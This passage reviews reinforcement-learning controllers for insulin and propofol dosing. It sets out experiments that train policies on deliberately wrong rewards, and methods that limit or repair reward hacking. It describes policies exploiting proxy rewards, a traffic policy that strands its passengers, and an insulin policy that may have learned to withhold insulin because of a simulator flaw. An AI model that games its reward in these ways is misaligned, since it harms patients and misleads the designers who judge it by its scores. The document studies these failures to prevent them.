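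The policies were compared with the doses that anaesthetists had given. In general surgery, the anaesthetists' typical deviation from a BIS of 50 was about 21 per cent, and the best pair of policies reduced it to 8 per cent. In thoracic surgery, the best pair reduced it from 22 per cent to 19 per cent, and two of the methods did no better than the anaesthetists to three decimal places. The methods also ranked differently on the two datasets, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

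Even the larger improvement is weak evidence of better care. The anaesthetists were not trying to hold BIS at 50. A patient kept at 40 for the whole operation is within the recommended band but counts as 20 per cent off target, and the anaesthetist may have had good reason to accept that level. The comparison is also between recorded BIS values, which include noise and the effects of surgery, and values predicted by the forest. The forest averages many trees, which smooths out rare and extreme events. Li and colleagues use this to explain its poor predictions of body temperature. The policies may therefore look steadier partly because the simulated patient's BIS varies less than a real patient's.

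A learned simulator also fails differently from a set of equations. In a PK/PD model, more propofol always lowers BIS. In surgical records, anaesthetists often give more propofol because BIS is rising, so a forest can associate larger doses with lighter anaesthesia. The records also contain no outcomes for doses that nobody gave, as was true of the recordings used for Emerson and colleagues' offline policies. For an overdose larger than any recorded dose, the forest averages outcomes from milder cases, so the overdose could appear harmless in training.

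Li and colleagues tested the forest on operations it had not trained on, and it predicted BIS accurately. But BIS usually changes little in 30 seconds, so even a forecast of no change would often be close. Small errors can also accumulate over the hundreds of steps in an operation. The test also used doses chosen by anaesthetists, who typically gave a large initial dose and then a nearly constant infusion. The trained policies changed the doses of both drugs rapidly, especially in the first half hour, so the forest had to predict responses to dosing patterns that were rare in its training records.

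Other researchers train controllers on recorded operations, without a simulator. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this in *Towards Safe Propofol Dosing during General Anesthesia Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they call the simulator-trained policies "still far from clinical application". A 2026 system for propofol and ketamine, described in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, also learns from recorded operations.

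## Experiments that train on a deliberately wrong reward

The trials on virtual patients had no agreed true reward, so nobody can tell from their scores how much a policy gained by exploiting its formula. To measure this, some groups define one formula as the true reward, deliberately train a policy on a different one (the proxy), and score the finished policy on both. They train and test on the same simulated patients, so a drop in true reward can't come from a difference between simulated and real patients.

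The insulin experiments of this kind use Fox and colleagues' version of the simulator, with the same readings and five-minute doses.

### Larger networks and a larger bill

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners exploit a faulty reward more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions, an Atari game and insulin dosing) and trained networks of very different sizes on them. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, and others measured the goal in only part of the system. The insulin proxy replaced one quantity with another.

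The insulin experiment used soft actor-critic, the algorithm from the 2020 trial, and trained the controller on a measure of glycaemic risk. The true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, which might matter to a patient with little money. An emergency visit for severe hypoglycaemia cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost $0.32. Larger networks reduced the health risk more than smaller ones, but they also gave more insulin, and the total cost rose.

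At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as 4,219 units of insulin, or twelve weeks' supply for someone who takes 50 units a day. The larger networks must therefore have used more than 4,219 extra units for every visit they prevented. Even five extra units a day cost $584 a year, so they save money only if they prevent at least one visit every 2.3 years.

In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. In the traffic task, for example, small networks let an automated car merge onto the motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left the passengers stranded. Pan and colleagues found no such threshold for insulin, so a designer would have had some warning from plotting cost against network size. The proxy alone would have shown a steady improvement.

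The true reward in this experiment is questionable. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the formula counts the cost of insulin and of emergencies caused by low glucose. They mention no cost for the complications that high glucose causes over years. Under that formula, the cheapest treatment is to give no insulin, since this costs nothing and causes no lows. The larger networks' behaviour counts as reward hacking only if we accept that the formula represents what the patient wants.

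Pan and colleagues also found that policies can hack a proxy that is positively correlated with the true reward. Most of their proxies had a positive correlation across test runs, even for policies that had hacked them, and only one traffic proxy had a negative correlation. This supports the earlier doubt about Beolet and colleagues' check, which judged rewards by their correlation with clinical metrics.

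### The same task with the roles reversed

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused the insulin task but swapped the two formulas, so that the policy trained on cost and health risk was the true reward. Hacking therefore meant giving too little insulin to keep the patient healthy, whereas in the 2022 experiment it meant giving more than the patient could comfortably pay for.

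Later papers tend to treat the two as one example. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) both train on cost and credit the task to Pan and colleagues without mentioning the swap. A summary table in the 2022 paper may have added to the confusion, because it contradicts the text by giving the objective as minimising health risk. Citing that paper for a policy that saved money at the expense of a patient's health reverses the experiment.

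The papers also describe the cost formula differently. Laidlaw and colleagues mention only the price of insulin, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues include hospital visits. Liu and colleagues call the proxy "expected patient cost" and identify the true reward as Magni risk.

### Hacking as a broken correlation

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost every useful proxy is hackable, so it can't distinguish a sensible proxy from a foolish one. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that could make this distinction, so they defined proxies relative to a *base policy*, an existing, tolerable way of doing the task. A formula counts as a proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive across the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

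The definition matches how people design rewards. A designer pictures ordinary treatment and writes a formula that tracks health under it. The formula may be wildly wrong at glucose levels that ordinary treatment never produces, and the policy can reach those levels during training. The choice of base policy matters a good deal, though, because a harmful new policy can outperform a poor base policy and so fall outside the definition.

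For insulin, the base policy was a neural network trained to imitate a PID controller. Laidlaw and colleagues started each new policy from this network and trained it on cost, either freely or with a penalty for departing from the base policy. They measured departure by comparing either the doses the two policies would give in the same situation or how often the policies reach each situation, which is called the *occupancy measure*. The occupancy measure can cover the patient's state alone or the state together with the dose. To calculate the size of a departure, they tried both the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence.

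| What the policy trained on | Restraint | Total health score (thousands) | Average Magni risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | None | −43.4 | 7.5 |
| Cost | States and doses reached, chi-squared | −47.6 | 8.3 |
| Cost | States and doses reached, KL | −48.9 | 8.5 |
| Cost | States reached, chi-squared | −54.7 | 9.5 |
| Imitation of PID (base policy) | – | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| Cost | Doses, KL | −73.4 | 12.7 |
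| Cost | Doses, chi-squared | −74.8 | 13.0 |
| Cost | None | −599.0 | 104 |

The totals are medians over five training runs. The last column is each total divided by 5,760, the number of steps that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for a 20-day episode of this task, assuming that the patient survives to the end.

Without restraint, training on cost made the health score more than eight times worse than the base policy's, with an average Magni risk of 104. A patient would have that risk at a steady glucose level of either 590 mg/dL or 35 mg/dL. The high value is more likely, because training on cost led the policy to give less insulin.

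The best restrained policy closed 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained directly on health. Training on cost probably improved health because of the hospital bills. If the formula charges for emergencies, a policy that stays near ordinary treatment can save money by avoiding them. The base policy was also easy to improve on. Its average risk of 12.6 is well above the median of 8.86 for Fox and colleagues' PID controller, though the two set-ups differ.

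### Why similar doses can lead to very different glucose

Constraining the doses prevented the catastrophe but did not improve on the base policy at any setting. Constraining the states worked much better because small differences in insulin accumulate.

Suppose a patient needs 0.15 units every five minutes, or 43 units a day, and a policy gives 0.135 instead. The difference of 0.015 units is small compared with the ordinary variation in doses, so it hardly affects a penalty on dose differences. By the end of the day, the patient is 4.3 units short. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the shortfall leaves it about 170 mg/dL higher, and the next day adds to it. Laidlaw and colleagues plot such a policy, which tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and ends up with glucose far outside the healthy range.

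A good controller would respond to the rise by giving more insulin. But the penalty only keeps the new policy close to what the base policy would do at the same reading. The base policy learned by imitation and may have had no examples at 500 mg/dL, so staying close to its doses there offers little protection.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on differences in action can't guarantee an improvement in general. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state that the policy can't leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy has a 1 per cent chance of slipping from good to bad at each step, and the new policy has a 2 per cent chance. In runs that begin in the good state, the new policy cuts that state's share of discounted time from about a half to a third. The proxy rewards the bad state, so the new policy earns more proxy reward. A heavier penalty doesn't help,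 because the example can be adjusted to have a discount factor closer to 1 and a smaller difference between the policies at each step, with the shares still near a half and a third.

TD3-BC and PAINT, two of the insulin methods described earlier, rely on this kind of restraint. The proof implies that similar doses don't guarantee similar glucose levels, not that either method will fail.

For occupancy measures, they do have a guarantee. The chi-squared divergence adds up, over all situations,

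(new share of time − base share)² / base share

so it becomes very large when a policy spends time where the base policy almost never went. The theorem then says

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared))

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose the base policy keeps glucose above 300 mg/dL for 1 per cent of the time, the new policy does so for 50 per cent, and *r* is 0.9. Counting only these two situations (above 300 or not), chi-squared is 24.3, and the proxy has to rise by more than 2.1 standard deviations before the theorem promises any benefit. If the new policy spends 2 per cent of the time above 300, a rise of 0.04 is enough.

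The theorem gives a lower bound but doesn't guarantee that any policy will exceed it. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy is better on both rewards but the bound is never above zero. The choice of divergence mattered little for insulin. When both states and doses were restrained, chi-squared gave −47.6 and KL gave −48.9, while restraining doses alone gave a result about 25 away from either.

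The occupancy measure of a neural-network policy is hard to calculate directly, so the experiments used a second network, called a discriminator, to estimate it. The discriminator learns to distinguish situations that the new policy produces from those that the base policy produces. During training, the new policy loses reward for situations that the discriminator classifies as unlike the base policy's.

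The strength of the penalty is harder to choose. With a chi-squared penalty on states and doses, three of the seven strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried beat the base policy. The weakest gave a health score of −164 and the strongest −113, both worse than the base policy's score. Under the theorem, the recommended strength depends on the correlation *r*, and for this task the three good settings correspond to values of *r* between about 0.87 and 0.995. A cautious designer who assumed that cost was almost uncorrelated with health would have chosen the strongest penalty and made the patient worse off. The scores in the table come from the best strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked using the true reward.

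### Repairing the reward by comparing treatment records

Restraint leaves the faulty formula in place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to correct it instead, with a method they call preference-based reward repair. It starts from the cost formula and adds a correction, which is a neural network with an initial output of zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current formula.
2. Simulate treatment under this policy and under a reference policy, here an imitation of a few PID runs.
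3. Ask which record is better in each pair, one from each policy.
4. Fit the correction so that the repaired formula agrees with the answers.

Many corrections would fit the same answers. If a cheap but harmful record loses to a reference record, the network can lower the harmful record's score or raise the reference record's score. The training favours lowering the harmful record's score, because raising the reference record's score would teach the next policy to copy the reference policy's mediocre treatment. It also discourages changing the scores of records that the original formula already ranked correctly.

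The method assumes that a faulty reward formula mostly errs by rewarding bad behaviour too highly. This does not fully hold here, because the cost formula also penalises good treatment for being expensive. Even so, the repaired reward produced better insulin policies than the alternatives tested, which included learning a reward from scratch and restraining the occupancy measure. After only two rounds of repair, the policy performed much better than those alternatives, and it also outperformed the reference policy. Removing the method's preference for lowering scores made the insulin results worse.

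No patient or doctor took part. A program generated the preferences from the true formula, with some randomness, so the answers contained the information that the designer was supposed to lack. Each round used 1,521 comparisons between stretches of treatment that lasted up to 6.7 days. At a minute per comparison, a clinician would need about 25 hours for one round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier answers only on a toy problem about watering tomatoes, where performance suffered when they added enough noise to lower a rater's accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent.

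The final repaired formula for insulin also failed when training ran far longer than it had during the repair. New policies trained on it did well at first, then deteriorated. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training did no harm. The insulin policies likely deteriorated because the comparisons had corrected the formula only for the kinds of treatment that appeared in the records. With more training, a policy can find treatments that no one has compared, where the formula may still be wrong.

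They suggest training for the same length as during the repair, which amounts to stopping before the policy finds the next fault. For insulin, that was 1.5 million steps per round, or about 14 simulated years, compared with the 50 million steps Laidlaw and colleagues used.

### Training against the worst reward that fits

Liu and colleagues treat the true reward as unknown. They assume that its correlation with the known proxy is *r*, a condition that many reward functions satisfy. Their method searches for the policy with the best worst-case performance across these functions.

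The calculation is simpler than it sounds. Once both rewards are on a common scale, the true reward is *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that has no correlation with the proxy. The worst case puts the lowest values of the unknown part exactly where the new policy spends more time than the base policy did. The policy therefore maximises

r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − (proxy gain)²)

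Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the whole departure from the base policy. The formula here penalises only the part that the proxy gain doesn't account for, because the unknown part of the reward can't make the rest harmful.

This expression is the exact worst case, so it can never be lower than the earlier guarantee, but how much it improves on that guarantee depends on the correlation *r*. For a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the earlier theorem allows a loss of up to 1.46 standard deviations of true reward when *r* is 0.5, while the exact worst case is a loss of 1. When *r* is 0.9, both guarantee a gain of about 0.14. Liu and colleagues used 0.9 for insulin, so the new formula can improve the guarantee only a little there.

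They report that their insulin policy had a better worst-case score than the policies trained with the 2024 method, but only a competitive score on Magni risk. The gain is therefore in how the policy would perform if the true reward were some other, hostile formula, and isn't evidence of better simulated glucose. They chose the correlation of 0.9 because it gave the best worst-case score of the several they tried, so it doesn't measure how closely cost follows health.

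For other tasks, they also use a version that treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and can show which features a policy is most vulnerable to. They left this version out for insulin because the cost and health formulas each consist of a single feature. They note that choosing a suitable combination of features is difficult without knowing what clinicians want.

Both methods depend on a discriminator to detect when a policy enters situations that the base policy never visited. Liu and colleagues argue that the 2024 experiments trained it too little, and they trained theirs for longer. Their most worrying result for insulin is that the discriminator still detected no unvisited situations for any policy. They suggest that it may have needed more training or may be unable to detect rare events.

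Laidlaw and colleagues checked their discriminator on the insulin task and found it accurate, but they tested it with a restrained policy, which by design stays mostly in familiar states. Severe hypoglycaemia is rare under any tolerable policy, so if the discriminator misses rare states, the penalty is weakest there, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

### How far a planted error resembles a real one

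These experiments show that a policy can learn to hack an insulin reward, and that the damage can be enormous even when the proxy tracks health under ordinary treatment. They provide very little evidence about how often real designers write such rewards. Pan and colleagues come closest to giving a rate, with five of nine proxies leading to a drop in true reward, but the researchers invented all nine to study the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings to ensure that hacking would occur when nothing restrained the policy. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it means their results can't be used to estimate how often hacking occurs.

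The three later papers are not independent cases either, because they all deliberately use the same wrong reward, based on cost instead of health, in the same simulator. If that combination of reward and simulator is unusually easy to exploit, this affects all three results.

How to weigh cost against health is also partly a dispute about values. In the 2022 experiment, the hack is a policy that gives more insulin and lowers health risk, while in the later ones it is a cheaper policy that gives less insulin, although nothing about the patient has changed. The cheaper policy may be a sensible compromise for a person who rations insulin because of its price. But no patient or doctor would defend a reward that treats a glucose reading of 30 mg/dL like one of 69.

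The unrestrained policy of Laidlaw and colleagues is a clear failure on any reasonable view, even if the goal is cheaper treatment. Its average risk was equivalent to a blood glucose of 590 mg/dL, and a real patient at that level would soon need expensive hospital care.

None of the insulin controllers in the trials above trained on cost alone, so the planted error is more extreme than the ones designers have made. The drug penalties in Basu and colleagues' insulin reward and in some propofol rewards are milder versions of this error. The incentive to end an episode early under Magni risk is probably a better model of an accidental error, since Fox and colleagues did not intend it.

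The remedies relied on the true reward, which a real designer would not have. One study used it to choose the strength of the penalty, and another used it to generate the preferences. A designer who had the true reward would simply train on it, which gave the best health score in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. The reported improvements are therefore closer to what the methods can achieve with ideal tuning or ideal feedback than to what a hospital should expect.

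Estimating how often reward hacking happens by accident would require a different experiment. Researchers would have to collect the rewards designers actually used, train policies on each with equal effort, and score them on outcomes clinicians had chosen beforehand.

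## Where simulators differ from real patients, and policies that relied on the difference

The experiments with planted rewards could not reveal faults in the virtual patients themselves, but comparisons with people can. For glucose, many of these comparisons come from the developers of the UVA/Padova simulator, who have revised it more than once after human studies showed that it lacked something.

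### Too few lows in the 2008 simulator

The 2008 version of the simulator made hypoglycaemia look rarer than it is, which makes a controller look safer than it would be in people. Visentin and colleagues reported in 2014 that patients in trials of closed-loop controllers had low glucose much more often than the virtual patients did.

Dalla Man and colleagues found a likely cause in the equation for glucose uptake by tissue. In the 2008 version, insulin's action does not change when plasma glucose is low. In people it does, as clamp studies had shown. Researchers in these studies keep a patient's insulin high and control glucose with a drip, and they found that insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level. The 2013 version therefore multiplies insulin's action on uptake by

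1 + r₁ × risk

where r₁ varies between virtual patients. The risk is zero at or above the patient's resting glucose, rises as glucose falls below that level, and stops rising at 60 mg/dL. It follows the same kind of formula as Kovatchev's risk index. With this change an overdose partly reinforces itself, because falling glucose strengthens the insulin already in the body.

The human data behind the change came from 32 people with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose the researchers lowered by 1 mg/dL a minute until it reached 50. Because they had not used tracers, they could not test the simulator's own equations, so they put the new multiplier into a simpler model. They fitted that model to the readings down to 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest, but the predictions were lower than the measured glucose. Dalla Man and colleagues had expected this, since the simpler model leaves out the body's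 defences against low glucose, and they took the gap as a measure of those defences. But a model that exaggerated insulin's effect below 60 would also predict glucose that was too low, so the test only weakly supports the exact strength of the effect.

The 2013 version also added glucagon, one of those defences, which makes the liver release more glucose after a delay. In many people with type 1 diabetes this response fades over the years. The developers gave each virtual patient a duration of diabetes, drawn from statistics on the age at which the disease begins, and weakened the response to match. They acknowledge that studies disagree about how fast the response fades.

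Two smaller corrections probably matter for policies too. Resting glucose is the level at which a patient settles on a well-chosen basal rate without meals or exercise. It averaged 140 mg/dL in the 2008 population, and the developers lowered the average to 120 to match the target in their own closed-loop trials. A virtual patient who rests 20 mg/dL higher can drop 20 mg/dL further before glucose is too low. The developers also began to reject virtual patients with implausible physiology, such as any whose glucose would settle at 300 mg/dL or less without insulin, which the random sampling of 2008 had not done.

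Simglucose reproduces the 2008 version, so most of the learned insulin policies described above trained on the equations that produced too little hypoglycaemia. Researchers still use simglucose; Huang and colleagues tested their 2026 controller on 20 of its simulated patients and described the simulator's clinical relevance and reliability as extremely high.

### What it means for a simulator to match a trial

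Visentin and colleagues compared the revised simulator with glucose records from a clinical trial and reported in their title that it "matches the glucose traces". This match is between populations, so a hundred virtual adults can together spend the right share of time at each glucose level even if none of them responds to insulin as any real person does. Two years later, Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2016) wrote in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* that the simulator represented the people in that trial, but that its equations had not yet been fitted to data from people with type 1 diabetes.

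A trial's records also reflect the doses its patients received. They contain little about what happens if a controller withholds insulin for three hours after a large meal, as a newly trained policy may do.

Beolet and colleagues report how Diabeloop's commercial controller performed both in the 100 people whose records they used and on virtual patients, which allows a rough comparison of a different kind.

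| Diabeloop's existing controller | In 100 people | On virtual patients |
|---|---|---|
| In range (%) | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Below 70 mg/dL (%) | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Above 180 mg/dL (%) | 30.3 | 26.5 |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 160.8 | 156.6 |

Time in range agrees to within two percentage points, yet the virtual patients spent almost three times as long below 70. Time in range alone would have made the simulator look accurate. The simulator produced too many lows, the opposite of the 2008 simulator's error. Part of the difference is probably behavioural, since real users eat when they feel low and sometimes change the suggested dose. The virtual patients were also not copies of these 100 people.

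Garry Steil, who has long worked on PID controllers for insulin, criticised the UVA/Padova simulator in *Best use of models to advance the artificial pancreas* (2018). Beolet and colleagues cite his paper as showing that the simulator may misrepresent how glucose behaves during hypoglycaemia and is too simple to be a benchmark. They do not specify which version he meant, which matters because the 2013 revision rewrote the part of the model he objected to. As applied to simglucose, at least, the criticism agrees with the developers' own findings.

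### One meal, one day and ten days

The 2008 and 2013 versions also differ from people in having no daily rhythm. *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which insulin worked less well after breakfast than after lunch or dinner. The group was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers built it into the simulator. When Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli later fitted the model to individual people over a day, sensitivity varied in everyone, with no specific pattern. A policy trained on a simulator in which every patient is resistant to insulin at breakfast would therefore learn a rule that fails for some people.

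In 2018, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues published a version of the simulator that added daily variation, a night-time rise in glucose and new models of sensor error. They wrote that this extended its "domain of validity" from a single meal to a single day, so the earlier versions were meant to be realistic for the hours after one meal. Fox and colleagues ran the 2008 equations for ten days at a time, and Laidlaw and colleagues' episodes lasted 20 days.

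Long runs are still useful for finding policies that fail even under these easy conditions. But each simulated day repeats the same physiology with different meals, so ten days test how the policy handles meals and sensor noise far more than how it handles a changing patient. Commercial software has the same limitation. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used version 3.2 of the UVA/Padova simulator and lists constant insulin sensitivity as an assumption that can limit simulations with several meals.

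*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that exercise is also missing. To include it, Resalat and colleagues combined a different glucose model, by Hovorka and colleagues, with equations for physical activity in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (2019). They used data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes to generate a virtual population, then built a virtual twin of each person and compared the time each pair spent in the target range. This check is easier to pass than one on new patients, because the same 20 people supplied the data for the model.

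In *Generative deep learning for the development of a type 1 diabetes simulator*, Mujahid, Contreras and colleagues (2024) list further influences that physiological simulators ignore, including illness, menstruation, alcohol, depression and other medication. Because they consider it impossible to write an equation for each, they trained a neural network to generate glucose values from insulin and carbohydrate, while training a second to distinguish those values from real ones. The data came from three groups of 27, 12 and 10 patients. Under a modern closed-loop controller, the generated patients behaved more like real patients than those of conventional simulators did.

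This approach may simulate ordinary days better, because the recordings contain the effects of illness and alcohol even where nobody wrote them down. But its predictions for doses that no patient received are as unreliable as those of the random forest that Li and colleagues trained on surgical records.

### When the BIS reading moves and the patient does not

A propofol simulator can model the drug or the monitor incorrectly. Parvinian and colleagues reviewed the evidence that developers offer for the patient models behind automated critical-care devices, including those that deliver anaesthetics. They distinguish validation, which should preferably use data not used to build the model, from calibration, in which developers adjust the model until it fits some data. Developers regularly present a good fit from calibration as though it were evidence that the model is credible.

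In the review's studies of blood pressure and fluids, groups often changed the parameters of a published model to represent patients who respond more or less strongly to a drug, but they rarely showed that the altered model still behaved like a real body. The propofol trials varied their patients in much the same way. Moore's group, for instance, added a constant to the BIS score.

Parvinian and colleagues recommend a framework from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that calls for more evidence for a model when its use carries more risk. A model for early design work therefore needs less evidence than one that determines which patients may use the device. Training a policy from scratch calls for a lot of evidence, because the policy learns everything it knows about dosing from the model and an engineer cannot easily inspect the result.

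The monitor is a weak point because it calculates BIS from electrical signals on the forehead, which come from forehead muscles and operating theatre equipment as well as the brain. Other drugs can also change the brain's rhythms without changing consciousness in the way the calculation assumes.

| Cause | Usual effect on BIS | Response of a controller that follows BIS | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
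| Muscle relaxant | Falls | Less propofol | Patient awake and unable to move |
| Ketamine | Rises | More propofol | Anaesthesia too deep, low blood pressure |
| Electrical noise | Often rises, or the signal disappears | More propofol, or no usable reading | Anaesthesia too deep, or no feedback |

The most alarming effect is that of muscle relaxants, which can lower the bispectral index (BIS) of people who are awake. In *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, Schuller, Newell and colleagues (2015) gave ten people relaxants without anaesthetic. All of them were conscious, but their BIS fell below 60, in some cases into the 40s, and a monitor would have classed them as adequately anaesthetised for surgery.

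A smaller shift is enough to make a controller underdose a patient. For Zaitri and colleagues' typical patient, a BIS of 50 normally means 3.4 milligrams of propofol per litre at the effect site. If a relaxant lowers the reading by 20 points, a controller that brings it back to 50 holds the patient at a depth that would otherwise give a BIS of 70. The propofol concentration at that depth is about 2.6 milligrams per litre, a quarter less than the patient needs.

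Ketamine, an anaesthetic and painkiller that anaesthetists often combine with propofol, speeds up the brain's electrical rhythms, so the monitor shows lighter anaesthesia although the patient has just received more anaesthetic. Interference from an electrosurgical knife, a pacemaker or a warming device can also look like fast brain activity.

None of this happens in the basic propofol simulator, where BIS depends only on the effect-site concentration. Moore's group added random noise and sudden shifts, but the shifts represented surgical stimulation, and the right response to most of them was more propofol. Training on such patients never includes a low BIS reading from a patient who is awake. Surgical recordings like those used for Li and colleagues' forest contain such disturbances, but a simulator can reproduce them only if its inputs include the cause, such as the relaxant dose.

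A PID controller that follows BIS makes the same mistake, whereas an anaesthetist knows when the relaxant was given and can discount the reading. Accuracy in simulation should therefore not be treated as accuracy about consciousness for either kind of controller, and the mistake is no reason to prefer older controllers to learned ones.

### A policy that waited for glucose to fall

Any of these faults could mislead a policy, and the best documented case of a policy that may have learned to rely on one comes from Diabeloop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Insulin Delivery in Type I Diabetes* (2022), Louis, Romero Ugalde and colleagues trained an insulin policy with evolution strategies, a method that runs many slightly altered copies of a neural network and shifts the network towards the copies that score best. They reported state-of-the-art results and wrote that the policy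 had recovered the basics of insulin therapy without any prior knowledge of it.

A year later, Beolet and colleagues pointed to a plot in that paper where, by their account, the simulated patient's glucose stays above 225 mg/dL for the whole period after a meal but the policy keeps the basal rate low. Most controllers would add insulin at that glucose level.

Beolet and colleagues think the simulator may be responsible. They trace it to a model that Hovorka and colleagues published in 2002, and say that glucose in that model always eventually returns to a steady state after a meal and never levels off at a high value. In a real person, glucose can stay high for many hours, for example after a fatty meal or when the infusion set is partly blocked.

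If they are right, the policy probably learned this behaviour as follows. When glucose was high after a meal, some copies of the network gave extra insulin and others waited. Glucose came down in both cases, but it came down sooner with the extra insulin, which was still acting when glucose reached a normal level and carried it too low. The copies that waited therefore scored better, and training moved the network towards them.

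A simplified example with made-up glucose values shows how large the incentive can be. The patient's glucose is 230 mg/dL, one extra unit of insulin lowers it by 40, and the penalty is the Magni risk. In the simulator, glucose will drop to 120 by itself.

| | Glucose later, no extra insulin | Magni risk | Glucose later, one extra unit | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient, glucose falls unaided | 120 | 1.1 | 80 | 16.1 |
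| Real patient, glucose stays high | 230 | 13.0 | 190 | 5.1 |

The simulated and real patients have the same glucose reading when the controller decides whether to give an extra unit of insulin, but waiting is better only for the simulated one. A policy trained only on the simulated patient will wait, and may keep waiting if glucose does not fall, so Beolet and colleagues warn of lasting hyperglycaemia after meals.

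The fault in this example is in the model, since the reward ranks all four outcomes sensibly. Changing the reward would not help much, because a heavier penalty for high glucose would make the policy too aggressive in patients whose glucose does come down. The incentive to end an episode early is a different problem, because it would remain even in a perfect simulator.

The case is only an inference from a plot. A low basal rate at 225 mg/dL is sometimes correct, such as when a large mealtime bolus has yet to take full effect. The policy may also have been badly trained, or its reward may have penalised low glucose so heavily that it gave less insulin in every situation. A test could separate these explanations by changing the simulator so that glucose sometimes stays high after a meal, training a second policy on it and checking whether that policy gives more basal insulin. Beolet and colleagues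 report no such test.

There is also some doubt about which simulator Louis and colleagues trained the policy on. Beolet and colleagues link the policy to Hovorka's model in one passage, but in another they cite the same 2022 paper to show how easy near-perfect control is in the UVA/Padova simulator. Louis and colleagues may have used both, but the explanation depends on how the training simulator behaves.

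Louis and colleagues, all six of them, worked at Diabeloop, according to the programme of the NeurIPS 2022 workshop where they presented their work. Beolet and colleagues, who made the criticism, worked there too, and three of the four, including Maxime Louis, had co-written the 2022 paper. They know the simulator and the policy well, which makes their reading more credible than an outsider's guess. They also had a reason to stress the dangers of simulators. Their 2023 paper argues for training on patient records instead, and Diabeloop, which has sold a controller in Europe since 2021, has a great many of those.

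### Why a flexible policy is more exposed

Beolet and colleagues generalise from this case. They argue that a PID controller with a mealtime calculator and an automatic cut-off before glucose lows is fairly robust to errors in the simulator, whereas reinforcement learning is "explicitly" aimed at overfitting it. They cite Emerson and colleagues' study for the PID controller's good performance, but that study was itself a simulation, so it can't show robustness to simulator errors. The argument still has a sound basis in how the two kinds of controller work.

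A PID controller has three adjustable constants. Tuning them on a faulty simulator can make the controller respond too strongly or too weakly, but it can't produce a rule such as "after a meal, leave high glucose alone". If glucose stays at 230 mg/dL and the target is 120, the accumulated-error term grows by 110 with every five-minute reading, and the dose grows with it until it reaches a limit. A neural network has thousands of weights and can represent that rule, along with any other that earns a high reward in the simulator.

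Searching over many policies adds to the problem. A policy's simulated score is its real quality plus an error due to the simulator, so choosing the highest score favours policies whose errors raise their scores. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of three will look better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by 3.2. Real candidates resemble one another, so the overestimate is smaller in practice. It is smallest for PID controllers, which have only three constants, because two settings of those constants usually behave alike and share the same errors.

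The PID controller's robustness has a drawback. Its growing dose is right for a blocked infusion set that the wearer will not notice for hours, but dangerous if the cause is a slow meal and glucose later drops on its own. The accumulated insulin would then push glucose too low. A flexible policy trained on an accurate simulator could learn to distinguish the two causes.

Because a controller keeps measuring the patient, it can correct for a simulator that gets the size of a drug's effect wrong. If a real person needs 20 per cent more insulin than any virtual patient, glucose rises, and the policy responds to the higher readings by giving more. The same feedback lets one propofol controller serve both sensitive and resistant patients. It does not help when the simulator's error has taught the policy the wrong response to a reading. Louis and colleagues' policy received the readings above 225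 mg/dL but, on Beolet and colleagues' interpretation, had learned that high readings after a meal call for no action.

Most of the safety rules in these studies guard against too much insulin. Beolet and colleagues cap the insulin rate and cut off delivery before low blood sugar, but neither rule would make a policy give insulin that it had wrongly withheld. Putting overdoses first is defensible because an overdose can kill within hours, while a missed dose usually does its damage more slowly. However, these rules don't address the suspected fault of the 2022 policy.

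Louis and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, a measure of how much the current situation differs from those the network was trained on. *Method for determining an uncertainty level of deep reinforcement learning network* (Louis, 2024), a patent held by Diabeloop, describes how a pump could switch to a conventional dosing algorithm when the measure exceeds a threshold. If a patient's glucose stays high, the switch might come late. A reading of 230 mg/dL an hour after lunch is well represented in the training data. The situation becomes unusual only when the high has lasted longer than any in the simulator, and the measure can detect that only if the network's inputs cover a long enough period.

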